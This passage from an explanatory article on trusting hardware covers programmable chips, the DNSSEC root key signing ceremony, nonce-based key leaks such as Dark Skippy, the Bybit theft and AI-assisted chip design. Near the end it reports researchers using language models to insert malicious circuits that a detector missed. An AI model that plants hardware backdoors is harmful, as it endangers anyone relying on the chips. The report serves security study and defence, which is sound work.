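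Huang's pocket computer, Precursor, instead uses a *programmable chip*, a grid of general-purpose cells that the owner connects by loading a file. The owner can compile the processor at home and randomize its layout. The factory can't know in advance which cells will handle the keys, so it would have trouble planting a backdoor in the right place, though it could still tamper with the part that loads the file. The processor runs at about 100 million cycles a second, roughly the speed of a mid-1990s desktop computer, which is fast enough for messages and passwords but too slow for a data centre.

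### Running the same check on several chips

People can sometimes compare results from different chips instead of inspecting one. For example, they can check a Lean proof by running the checker on an Intel server, a phone and an old laptop. A malicious chip could make a false proof pass on one of them, but all three would need matching backdoors to fool someone who compared the results.

The Ritual employee observes that adding operators makes a wrong answer easier to detect but also gives thieves more places to steal data. If each of five machines has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that all five are compromised is about three in ten million, so a false result will almost never go unnoticed. But if all five hold the same key, a single compromised machine is enough to leak it.

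People can check public results, such as proofs, signatures and factors, on hardware they don't trust, but they have to choose a device for their private keys and protect it.

### Keeping people in the loop

One of the most carefully protected keys belongs to the Domain Name System, which turns internet names such as example.org into numerical addresses. DNSSEC, its signed version, lets computers detect forged answers. Each level of the system signs the keys of the level below, starting from a single root key. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, keeps the root key in *hardware security modules* at two guarded sites in the United States. These sealed devices can sign with a key but are built not to release it.

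Each site has seven officers from the internet community, and at least three must attend a signing ceremony, normally held four times a year:

1. A staff member opens a safe containing small locked boxes. The officers unlock theirs and take out smart cards in sealed bags.
2. Another staff member opens a second safe and takes out the module and a laptop with no hard disk. Everyone compares the numbers on the seals with those recorded last time.
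3. The administrator starts the laptop from a removable disk, and the witnesses compare the disk's fingerprint with the published one.
4. Three officers insert their cards, which activate the module.
5. The administrator loads the keys that the company Verisign will use to sign the root's records for the next three months. A Verisign representative confirms the file's fingerprint.
6. The module signs the keys, and the staff seal the equipment in new bags and lock it away.

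ICANN broadcasts the ceremony and publishes the script. In April 2020, during the pandemic, several officers mailed the keys to their boxes instead of travelling, and staff produced enough signatures to last nine months. Viewers could see that fewer independent people were in the room than usual.

The form of RSA that DNSSEC uses makes it difficult for a rigged module to leak the key through its signatures. Each message has exactly one valid signature, so the module can't hide information in its choice of signature. Many elliptic-curve schemes use a new secret number for each signature, and a rigged device can choose numbers that reveal the key to its maker. Dark Skippy, an attack that researchers demonstrated against Bitcoin wallets in 2024, did this with only two signatures. Some wallets now let the user's computer contribute to the secret number and check that the device used the contribution.

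Many banks and companies also use modules that require several key holders to be present. Splitting a key among cards, as in Shamir's method, protects it in storage, but the module may reassemble it to sign. The holders then have to trust the module to refuse to sign if too few of them are present. A system can instead require a separate signature from each of three devices, and anyone with the public keys can check all three.

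People also need to know what they are signing. An infected computer can show a payment of $100 while sending the signing device a request for $100,000, so some devices have their own screen. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though several people had to approve the transfer on such devices. The thieves had altered the web page that staff used to prepare transfers so that it showed a routine payment. The devices displayed the real instruction, but in a form the signers couldn't readily interpret, and they approved it.

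| Control | What a witness can check | What the witness takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Root key ceremony | Who attended, whether the seals match and whether the signature is valid | The module chose the key at random, and no other copy has leaked |
| One module, several cards | Three people inserted cards | The module would have refused two |
| Several separate signatures | Three different keys signed the same message | Each holder controls their own key and understood the message |
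| Separate display | The recipient and amount on the screen are the intended ones | The device signs only what it shows and doesn't leak the key |

### Chips that AI systems help to design

AI systems have begun to change circuit designs. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future AI chip by removing unnecessary bits. Engineers could understand a change this small, but if AI systems make thousands, people will have far more to inspect and fewer colleagues who can explain each choice. AI can also help attackers. In 2024 Md Omar Faruque and colleagues used language models to add malicious circuits to chip designs, and a machine-learning detector missed all the working ones they tested.

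Chip designers already have a strong defence against unwanted changes, called *equivalence checking*. A program connects the old and new circuits to the same inputs, combines their outputs with ⊕ and tries to prove that the result is always zero. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, far too many to test, but a solver can often prove the result for all of them. Some solvers write out a proof that a much smaller program can check. Engineers can then accept an AI system's redesign without understanding it, as long as they trust the original circuit. The method can't help when there is no original, and it compares only design files, so it can't show whether the factory built the chip as designed.

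Equivalence checking would also have missed the leak in Infineon's elliptic-curve code, because the signatures were correct. Anish Athalye and colleagues (2024) addressed timing leaks with proofs that cover a module's software and processor together. One of their modules makes elliptic-curve signatures on the small processor that OpenTitan uses. They proved that an attacker who controls the module's inputs and watches its output wires at every clock cycle learns nothing beyond what the specification allows. The proof doesn't cover electromagnetic signals, which Roche used to recover the YubiKey's key.
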